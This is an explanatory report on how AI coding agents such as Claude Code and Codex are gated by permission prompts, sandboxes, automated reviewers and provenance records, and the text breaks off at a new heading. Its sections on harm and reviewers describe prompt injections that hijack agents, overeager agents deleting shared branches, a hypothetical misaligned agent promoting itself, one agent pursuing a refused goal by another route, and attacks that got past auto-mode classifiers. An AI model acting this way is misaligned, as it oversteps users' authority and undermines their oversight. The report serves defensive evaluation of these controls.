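# Permission, sandboxing and provenance controls for software development by AI agents

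## How do coding agents run code, and where can their work be controlled?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, changes the code, installs any software the change needs, runs the tests and often sends the result to the developer's colleagues for review. It frequently does this with the developer's access rights, so a bad command from the agent can do as much damage as one from the developer.

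Permission controls determine whether an agent's action may run. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Provenance controls record where software came from and how it was built, so that people can check this after the agent has finished.

### A small task and the terms it needs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a charting library to a web application, test it and open a pull request. Carrying out this short request involves most of the tools and systems used in modern software development.

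The application's code is stored in a repository, a project folder that also holds the history of every file. A commit is a change to one or more files. Git, the program that keeps the history, gives each commit a unique ID and records who made it and when. Developers usually commit to a branch, a parallel version of the repository, and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch that the project's collaborators accept or reject. On GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, a team can also protect its main branch so that changes can't be merged until they pass the tests and receive the approvals the team requires.

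The charting library is a dependency, code from elsewhere that the application needs to work. It comes as a package from a package registry, a public or private store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. In SLSA, an industry framework for securing the software supply chain, the registry is the distribution channel between those who build software and those who use it. A charting library tends to have dependencies of its own, so one install command can bring in many packages that nobody named. The lockfile records exactly which packages and versions were installed. With that file in the repository, teammates and automated builds install exactly the same set, according to npm's *package-lock.json*.

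Those builds are run by continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds, tests and often publishes code when it changes. CI jobs, developers and agents all have to prove their identity to GitHub or npm, often with a token, a string of characters used in place of a password. Anyone who copies the token can generally use it too.

Ordinary programs run on top of the kernel, the core program of the operating system, and cannot access the disk or the network directly. To open a file or a connection, they send a request to the kernel, which allows or refuses it. This makes the kernel a natural place to enforce limits.

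### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the actions that the model requests and enforces the rules on them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives much the same one for Claude Code. On the charting task it would run roughly like this:

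1. The harness builds a prompt from the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for an action. The first might be to read the file that lists the application's dependencies.
3. The harness checks the call against its rules. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the developer.
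4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now request the next action, say the command that installs the library.
5. The cycle repeats until the model answers with a plain message and no tool call. Control then returns to the developer.

In Anthropic's worked example, an agent fixes failing tests in four steps. It runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests, and finally reports that all three pass. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls, and Anthropic's developer kit does not limit the number unless the developer sets a limit.

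Permission controls apply at the check in step 3. The simplest is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. On a job with dozens of calls, approving many routine requests makes users less attentive, a problem called approval fatigue. Harnesses therefore also offer allow rules (saved settings that let a class of actions run without asking) and action classifiers (models that decide in place of the user whether an action may run). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written policies.

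Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the rules allow file reads and searches. They also allow edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review those through Git. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and edits outside the folder. On the charting task, the agent could read the code and write the new chart page without a classifier check, but the install command and the test run would each need one unless a narrow allow rule covered them. By November 2026, auto mode was the built-in default for terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Users can still switch to a manual mode that asks before every edit and shell command.

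The harness returns a refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the session continues. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

Checking a command before it runs also leaves a gap, because the harness checks only the text of the install command, which may start many other programs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two settings, probably for this or a similar reason. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission, and the sandbox determines what a command can technically do, whether or not anyone approved it. On a developer's machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox; other designs run the agent's commands in a separate virtual machine. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools that a developer connects from elsewhere must provide their own safeguards.

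### Where the agent runs

The same loop can run on a developer's machine, in a hosted environment or in a CI job, and its commands can access quite different resources in each.

On a developer's machine, Claude Code can access the project folder, the terminal and, if the developer permits it, files elsewhere. The terminal matters most because, according to Anthropic, the agent can use it to run any command the developer could run. That can include programs already logged in to GitHub or a cloud provider. Codex is more restricted by default. Its commands can write only inside the current workspace and have no network access, so it would have to ask before downloading the charting library.

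Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* describes how a hosted session works. The service clones the repository into an isolated virtual machine, runs the developer's setup script if there is one, applies the network settings, and lets the agent work. It then pushes the finished branch to GitHub for review. The service does not copy files and settings that exist only on the developer's machine. The default network settings allow access to common package registries and a list of other approved sites, so the agent can install packages such as a charting library.

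Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a proxy that keeps the developer's real GitHub token outside the virtual machine. The session sends a restricted substitute, which the proxy replaces with the real token before forwarding the request. This is a credential broker, a separate process that adds the real credential to a request so that the agent never holds it. Ordinary environment variables are not protected this way, and any command in the session can read them.

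OpenAI's hosted version of Codex splits each session into a setup phase and an agent phase. During setup, scripts have internet access and can use any secrets the developer has stored. The service removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. If the agent needed a new charting library, the setup script would have to install it beforehand, or the developer would have to turn on internet access.

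In CI the agent runs as a job alongside the builds and tests, often with nobody watching. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a common setup in which someone starts the job by mentioning the agent in a pull request comment. By default that person needs write access to the repository, and the job rejects bots that the team has not listed. The agent can also run on a schedule. The sample workflow gives the job permission to change code, pull requests and issues, along with a stored key for billing model use. GitHub also creates a token for every CI job. The token works for one repository and expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. CI is delicate because the same service often publishes the finished software, so a job that goes wrong can affect people who have never heard of the project.

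### How an agent comes to do harm

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The charting task can illustrate each in a low-stakes setting.

In overeager behaviour, the agent has the right goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. For example, an agent asked for one library might also upgrade every other dependency because some of them are old. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misinterpreted an engineer's instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action extend. It might assume a database is a private test copy, clear it before running the chart tests, and wipe a colleague's sample data.

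In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in content the agent reads, and these divert it from the user's task. For example, a web page about charting libraries might contain a hidden request to praise one of them, and the agent might then include that praise in its pull request. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. It might add a note to the project recommending that the same model do all future work, even though nobody asked for the note and it doesn't help with the charts.

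Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. A check on actions does not need to determine why the model requested them.

This is much harder on a fifth route, where an agent chooses a charting library in good faith, installs what the developer asked for, and brings in a malicious package. The install command looks the same as a harmless one because the malicious code is inside the package. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists malware as a separate risk from prompt injection. The package's code can run at several points. Some packages carry scripts that run during installation, but from version 12, released in July 2026, npm's install tool skips the install scripts of dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The library's ordinary code still runs when the agent tests the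 chart page, and again in the browser of everyone who opens the application.

### Preventing, limiting and tracing

A control can be designed to prevent a harmful action, to limit the damage if the action happens anyway, or to help people later trace what happened. All three kinds can be used in the charting task.

| Step | Prevent | Limit the damage | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and the library's documentation | Rules on which files and sites the agent may open | Sandbox that hides private files | Session log |
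| Install the library | Permission prompt or action classifier; minimum release age | Sandbox around the install, with a short list of permitted sites | Lockfile |
| Edit the code | Permission prompt or allow rule | Sandbox that confines writes to the project; file snapshots | Commit history |
| Run the tests | Permission prompt or action classifier | Sandbox with no valuable credentials inside | Session log |
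| Push the branch and open the pull request | Permission prompt or action classifier; protected main branch | Scoped credential or credential broker | Label for AI-written code |
| Merge, build and publish through CI | Required tests and human review | Trusted publishing | Build provenance; software bill of materials |

A minimum release age blocks package versions newer than a set age, which gives others time to spot a bad one. A scoped credential works only for certain resources and actions, and only for a set time. Trusted publishing applies the same idea to the package registry by giving the CI job a short-lived identity, so nobody has to store a publishing token. Build provenance is an attestation, or signed statement, that links a published package to its source code and the build that produced it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a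 piece of software.

The columns overlap in places. A sandbox without network access prevents uploads and also limits what a malicious package can do with any file it reads. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a botched chart page in seconds. But Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, so permission settings have to stop harmful actions there before they run.

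Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result in a plain text file on the developer's machine. This file helps the developer reconstruct a session, but it isn't shared with the code. The lines crediting the agent in a commit or pull request are shared with the code, but the developer can edit or remove them in the settings.

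## Do people read the permission prompts they approve?

As far as anyone has measured, people mostly don't read the permission prompts they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see. When Anthropic showed each of 1,053 testers one clearly dangerous command, about six in seven approved it. Many approvals also cover more than the action shown, so a careless approval can still matter weeks later.

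### What a yes can cover

Even Claude Code's manual mode requires no approval for reading files in the project or running a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder's contents.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that wants to run a project's tests with `npm test`. The prompt shows a short description and the command, and the user has four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands that start with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. A plain yes covers one run. "Don't ask again" saves an allow rule that also applies to every later session in that repository. If the agent has chained several commands together, one click can save up to five rules.

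Rules match the text of a command, and an asterisk stands for any text. The rule `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows every Git command, including those that discard work. A rule for an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python, is broader still. A user who allows every command starting with `python` has allowed nearly anything, because Python will run whatever code the agent writes.

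Users can also write deny rules, which take priority over allow rules. But deny rules match text too, and Anthropic warns that they aren't a security boundary around a program.

Permission modes go further by removing whole kinds of prompt. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. Claude Code shows a warning when someone first uses this mode, and later sessions skip it once the user has accepted it. Deny rules still apply in bypass mode. Claude Code also prompts the user before a deletion if it detects that the target is, for example, their whole home folder, though recent versions let users turn that prompt off.

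| The user's choice in Claude Code | What then runs without asking | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | This one action | Once |
| Yes to file edits for the session | Further edits of that kind | Until the session ends |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Every command that fits the saved pattern | All later sessions in that repository |
| Hand-written allow rule | Whatever the pattern matches, up to every shell command | Until someone removes the rule |
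| Accept-edits mode | Editing, moving and deleting files in the working folder | Until the user changes mode |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | Until the user changes mode |

Codex, by contrast, normally asks only when an action has to leave its sandbox. According to OpenAI, users can turn off these prompts with the "never" policy, or remove both the prompts and the sandbox with full access.

### How often users say yes

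The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic had earlier given 93% in its engineering post on auto mode, a feature it introduced in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026). Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different groups of users.

A high approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence that people don't read the prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even a careful user would approve nearly all of those.

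In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and normally it can't edit anything until the user approves. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently do read when the text is about the work they asked for. The thirteenfold difference doesn't measure alertness to danger, because rejecting a plan is the ordinary way to ask for a better one, and people may do it over a matter of taste.

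As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand in their settings files, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with interpreter rules, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything run. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

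Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where there are hardly any prompts to read.

Codex users behave similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people frustrated by prompts switch to full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second instance of itself with the limits switched off.

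In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 720 had to leave the sandbox, and each of those would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Someone who wants to leave an agent working overnight therefore has a strong reason to look for a broader permission rule.

### One dangerous command per tester

Usage data can't show how many dangerous commands people let through, because nobody knows how many there were. To measure this, Anthropic planted some.

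Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

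The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the person alone blocked 6, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

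If a command ran only when both the person and the classifier allowed it, they would have blocked 943 commands. That is 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, so the person adds about half a percentage point.

The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, which is where a second reviewer is most useful. They blocked only 5% of those 116 commands, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, not 6.

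Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts piled up, from about 17% of those that came early in a session to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who click through prompts faster anyway. Approval fatigue is still the natural explanation for the drop, but it doesn't explain why testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands.

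There are good reasons to be cautious about the 13.6% figure. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It didn't list the commands or say how much programming experience the testers had. It also didn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked in the study, which matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands.

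The testers were also working on strangers' code and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer looking at a command aimed at their own production database would probably do better, but real developers have deadlines and see far more than 50 prompts. The 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular team, but with a gap of 75 percentage points between the two reviewers, it could be far off without changing which one did better.

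### What developers say they do

Developers describe their own habits more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher.

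These are different people from Anthropic's testers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Someone can also read a command carefully and not understand what it will do. Still, the claim that developers check the prompts is based on self-report, in this case from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media.

The interviews help explain why people click through permission prompts. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests all looked alike. A third said that, with a three-hour deadline, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

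People do read some prompts more carefully than others, though. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Most also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or let it act as the machine's administrator (56.1%). Prompts that make dangerous requests look unusual could therefore help, but most shell commands look alike unless one reads them closely.

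The problem predates coding agents. Security researchers call the underlying process habituation, meaning that people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. Vance and colleagues tracked habituation to security warnings in 2018 with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that Android users paid limited attention to the permissions that apps requested and often didn't understand them. Salerno and colleagues point out that a coding agent's requests are harder to judge than an app's, because the agent picks its commands as it goes and the developer must decide whether each one fits the task.

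So many users ignored early browser warnings about websites with unverified identities that some people wanted to abolish the warnings. According to Wang and colleagues, designers instead simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and users' behaviour improved a great deal.

### Deciding in advance

People who tire of answering the same question could perhaps answer it once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

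People in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the person to decide on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set four standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
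|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model filters, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person writes standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules did worst. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the filtered design did not. The rules did badly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them as prompts, which they then approved. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, yet they felt about as much in control as users in the other groups.

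Even so, 59.6% is well above 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. Overreach also made up more than a third of the actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People probably catch more when they can understand the request and have recently seen a bad one. Neither condition usually holds in real coding work. Yan's study also has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because participants had no money or data of their own at stake.

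### The case for keeping a person in the loop

Even if people approve nearly everything, Wang and colleagues argue, agents should still ask them, because only the user knows what the user wants. An instruction such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files matter or what the user would hate to lose, and a better model can't supply information that nobody gave it. They cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which clarifying questions raised agents' success on vague software tasks by up to 74%.

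They also don't trust a model to be the final judge of another model, since the same planted instructions might mislead both. By contrast, if a user limits the agent to one folder, an ordinary program can enforce that limit every time.

Wang and colleagues found that all 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 kept a person in the security loop, and they took this as the industry's settled view. That argument is weaker now, because four months later Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code. A person no longer reviews each risky command, though users still set the classifier's boundaries, and Claude Code goes back to asking for their approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

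The argument that developers have private knowledge of their projects is stronger, and the tester study provides little evidence about it. The planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, and the testers knew nothing about the project that could have given them an advantage over a classifier. A developer who knows that the database named "test" holds a customer's records might stop a command that looks harmless to everyone else. The six commands that only a person caught probably understate how much a project's owner can add, if the owner is paying attention.

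Anthropic seems to agree, writing that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The evidence against asking people to approve every command is much stronger than the evidence against asking them at all.

### Fewer and better prompts

The most common proposal is to prompt users less often. Sandboxes help by letting low-risk commands run without a prompt. Wang and colleagues also want approval to depend on risk, so that reading a project file needs no prompt but changing a system file does. One research system of this kind, RTBAS, stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and made the agent only 2% less useful, but no product in their survey had adopted the approach.

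Fewer prompts save time, but they may not make people more careful. In Yan's study, the filter cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but the people who used it blocked no more of the overreach than those who saw all 18. The session was too short to reveal much about fatigue, which builds up over days of work.

Another option is to ask users for the decision when they review the plan, a stage at which they already push back. Wang and colleagues propose that the agent look for ambiguities before it starts and ask about them while the user is still thinking about the task. However, approving a plan can allow a great deal at once. In Claude Code, the first option on the approval prompt normally starts the work in auto mode. The user has then agreed to the intended steps, but not to what the agent might do after reading a prompt injection an hour later. People may also want later checkpoints. In a study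 by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

Prompts could also show more of the information users need to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks fine unless the user knows that the agent copied the raw invoices into that file several steps earlier.

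One study compared four permission prompts by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 32.5%. The approval rate was 24.2% with a prompt that stated the combined consequence in one place.

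Most of that improvement came from giving people the information at all. The further improvement from the log to the stated consequence could be due to chance in a study of this size. With the better prompt, the median decision also took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. At that pace, 50 prompts take nearly half an hour, so a prompt like this only makes sense for a few important actions.

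Salerno and colleagues propose that a prompt should show whether and how the user can undo the action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation when they can't. If the prompt for deleting a file that Git can restore looks the same as the prompt for wiping a disk, people learn to approve both without reading.

Developers' past approvals can be a poor guide for automating future ones. Wang and colleagues mention a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But if a developer approved the last 200 requests out of habit, a model trained on those approvals learns to reproduce that habit.

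One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusal. The researchers want users to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Claude Code lets users send the agent a reason when they refuse a request. The reason may influence what the model tries next, but Anthropic says that instructions to the model don't change what Claude Code allows. To change that, the user needs a deny rule, which blocks only commands whose text matches the rule.

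## Can an automated reviewer replace the person who approves?

The public evidence favours an automated reviewer over a person who clicks through permission prompts. But an automated reviewer is a poor substitute for someone who knows the project and reads each command, mostly because users leave so much out of their requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents with vague requests. The agents' built-in reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope.

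### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented automated reviewer. According to Anthropic, every action goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. The user's own rules come first, including ask rules, which force a prompt. The next checks exempt reading, as well as edits inside the project folder to all but certain protected files. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier.

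The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to lean towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise the second stage reasons through the same material step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slow, compute-heavy reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

Both stages work from a list of block rules and exceptions. In March 2026 the list had more than twenty block rules, covering irreversible deletion, data leaks, weakened security, code from untrusted sources and interference with other people's work. Under the instructions on consent, whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a bulk deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question.

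After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run, which has no user to prompt, when it reached the limit on blocks. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

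Agents can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. The classifier checks the assignment before the subagent starts, because from inside the subagent any assignment looks like a request from the user. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and report. If the report fails this review, the main agent still receives it with a warning attached.

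### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the tool results because prompt injections arrive in them. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic left both kinds of text in. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

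The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine what a command refers to. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, nothing in the classifier's input shows whose job that was. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection. It has since given the classifier a few facts that don't come from the agent. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks for such work itself and passes the result to the classifier. Before a push, the classifier's input also includes whether the destination is public.

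The main agent still has to read web pages and files, so a separate probe scans that content first. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but leaves the content in place. To succeed, an injection therefore has to evade the probe or work despite its warning, divert the agent, and lead it to take an action that a classifier, which never reads the injected text, accepts as fitting the user's request.

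### Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex agent works inside the sandbox without review, and the reviewer handles only requests to go beyond it, such as to make a blocked network connection or edit files outside the permitted folders. On the charting task, the reviewer would normally check the library download but not the test run, whereas Claude Code's classifier would normally check both.

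The reviewer is a second Codex agent, and it reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. Its input includes tool results and the updates that the main agent showed the user, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. The extra information helps the reviewer find out whose job a job number refers to, but exposes it to anything an attacker has planted in the tool results.

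When the reviewer denies a request, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still deny it.

Auto-review is optional. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends starting most tasks in the mode that asks the user, and desktop users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the menu. By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, according to Trębacz and colleagues. In their snapshot of 720 requests to leave the sandbox, the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

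### What the error rates mean in practice

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Anthropic published both for auto mode in March 2026, using three sets of actions:

- Of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.
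- Of 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, it missed 17%.
- Of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. With the rates for real traffic and real overeager actions, the classifier would do roughly this:

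| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| Total | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

Five in six blocks would be false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones. The table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict what any team would see, because its rates come from two different test sets and the 10 dangerous actions are an assumption.

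Anthropic added the second stage to reduce false alarms. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions, which would mean about 850 false alarms in the same example. The second stage cuts these to 40 but lets through roughly one more dangerous action.

False alarms do little harm when the agent can try another way, but they make block counts hard to interpret. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless actions would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one block.

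In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. As of March, Anthropic hadn't found a prompt change that fixed this without doing more harm than good. According to the current documentation, an approval must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. This requirement seems aimed at the same problem, but Anthropic didn't update the 17% figure when it made auto mode the default in August.

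OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two products. Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of synthetic injections meant to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate was 9.8% when OpenAI also included deletions and tampering, though OpenAI considers many of the additional misses too minor to block. Auto-review agreed with users on 99.1% of the real requests they had approved. Some of its rejections in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct, since people approve requests so readily.

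### Anthropic's later tests

Anthropic's August announcement added three pieces of evidence besides the study of 1,053 testers. The first came from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's own safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

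Selection could explain some or all of that gap. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes production changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have contained riskier work. The flagging may also have worked differently in the two modes. For example, if a blocked attempt is enough to flag a session, the flagged auto-mode sessions would include many in which nothing bad happened. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions or say how the flagging works.

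The second piece is a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of these attacks that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

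This result is stronger than a score on the shared set would be, because Anthropic can't have tuned the classifier to the held-out attacks. But the stricter classifier may also block more harmless actions, and Anthropic didn't report how many. Anthropic arranged the pilot and published the results, but didn't say whether it paid Apollo.

Anthropic did commission the third test, by a company called Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 prompt-injection scenarios, run ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026:

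| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex full access | 19.03% |

These results provide very little evidence about auto mode. With no reviewer, the Claude models resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks, so the classifier and the probe had almost none left to stop. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop and reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. The test is better evidence of a difference between the models than between the two reviewers. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection instead of the companies' products, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

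The 720 failed attempts are also weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be, because they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with about 4% of such scenarios working. Real attackers, however, don't choose their attacks at random. Later in August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a targeted attack succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of attempts.

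The study by Yang and colleagues fits both results. Its tests included 244 prompt-injection cases from an older public benchmark, and none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Current models seem to cope well with familiar attacks, but this is weak evidence that they would resist a new one designed for a particular product.

### What happens when the request is vague

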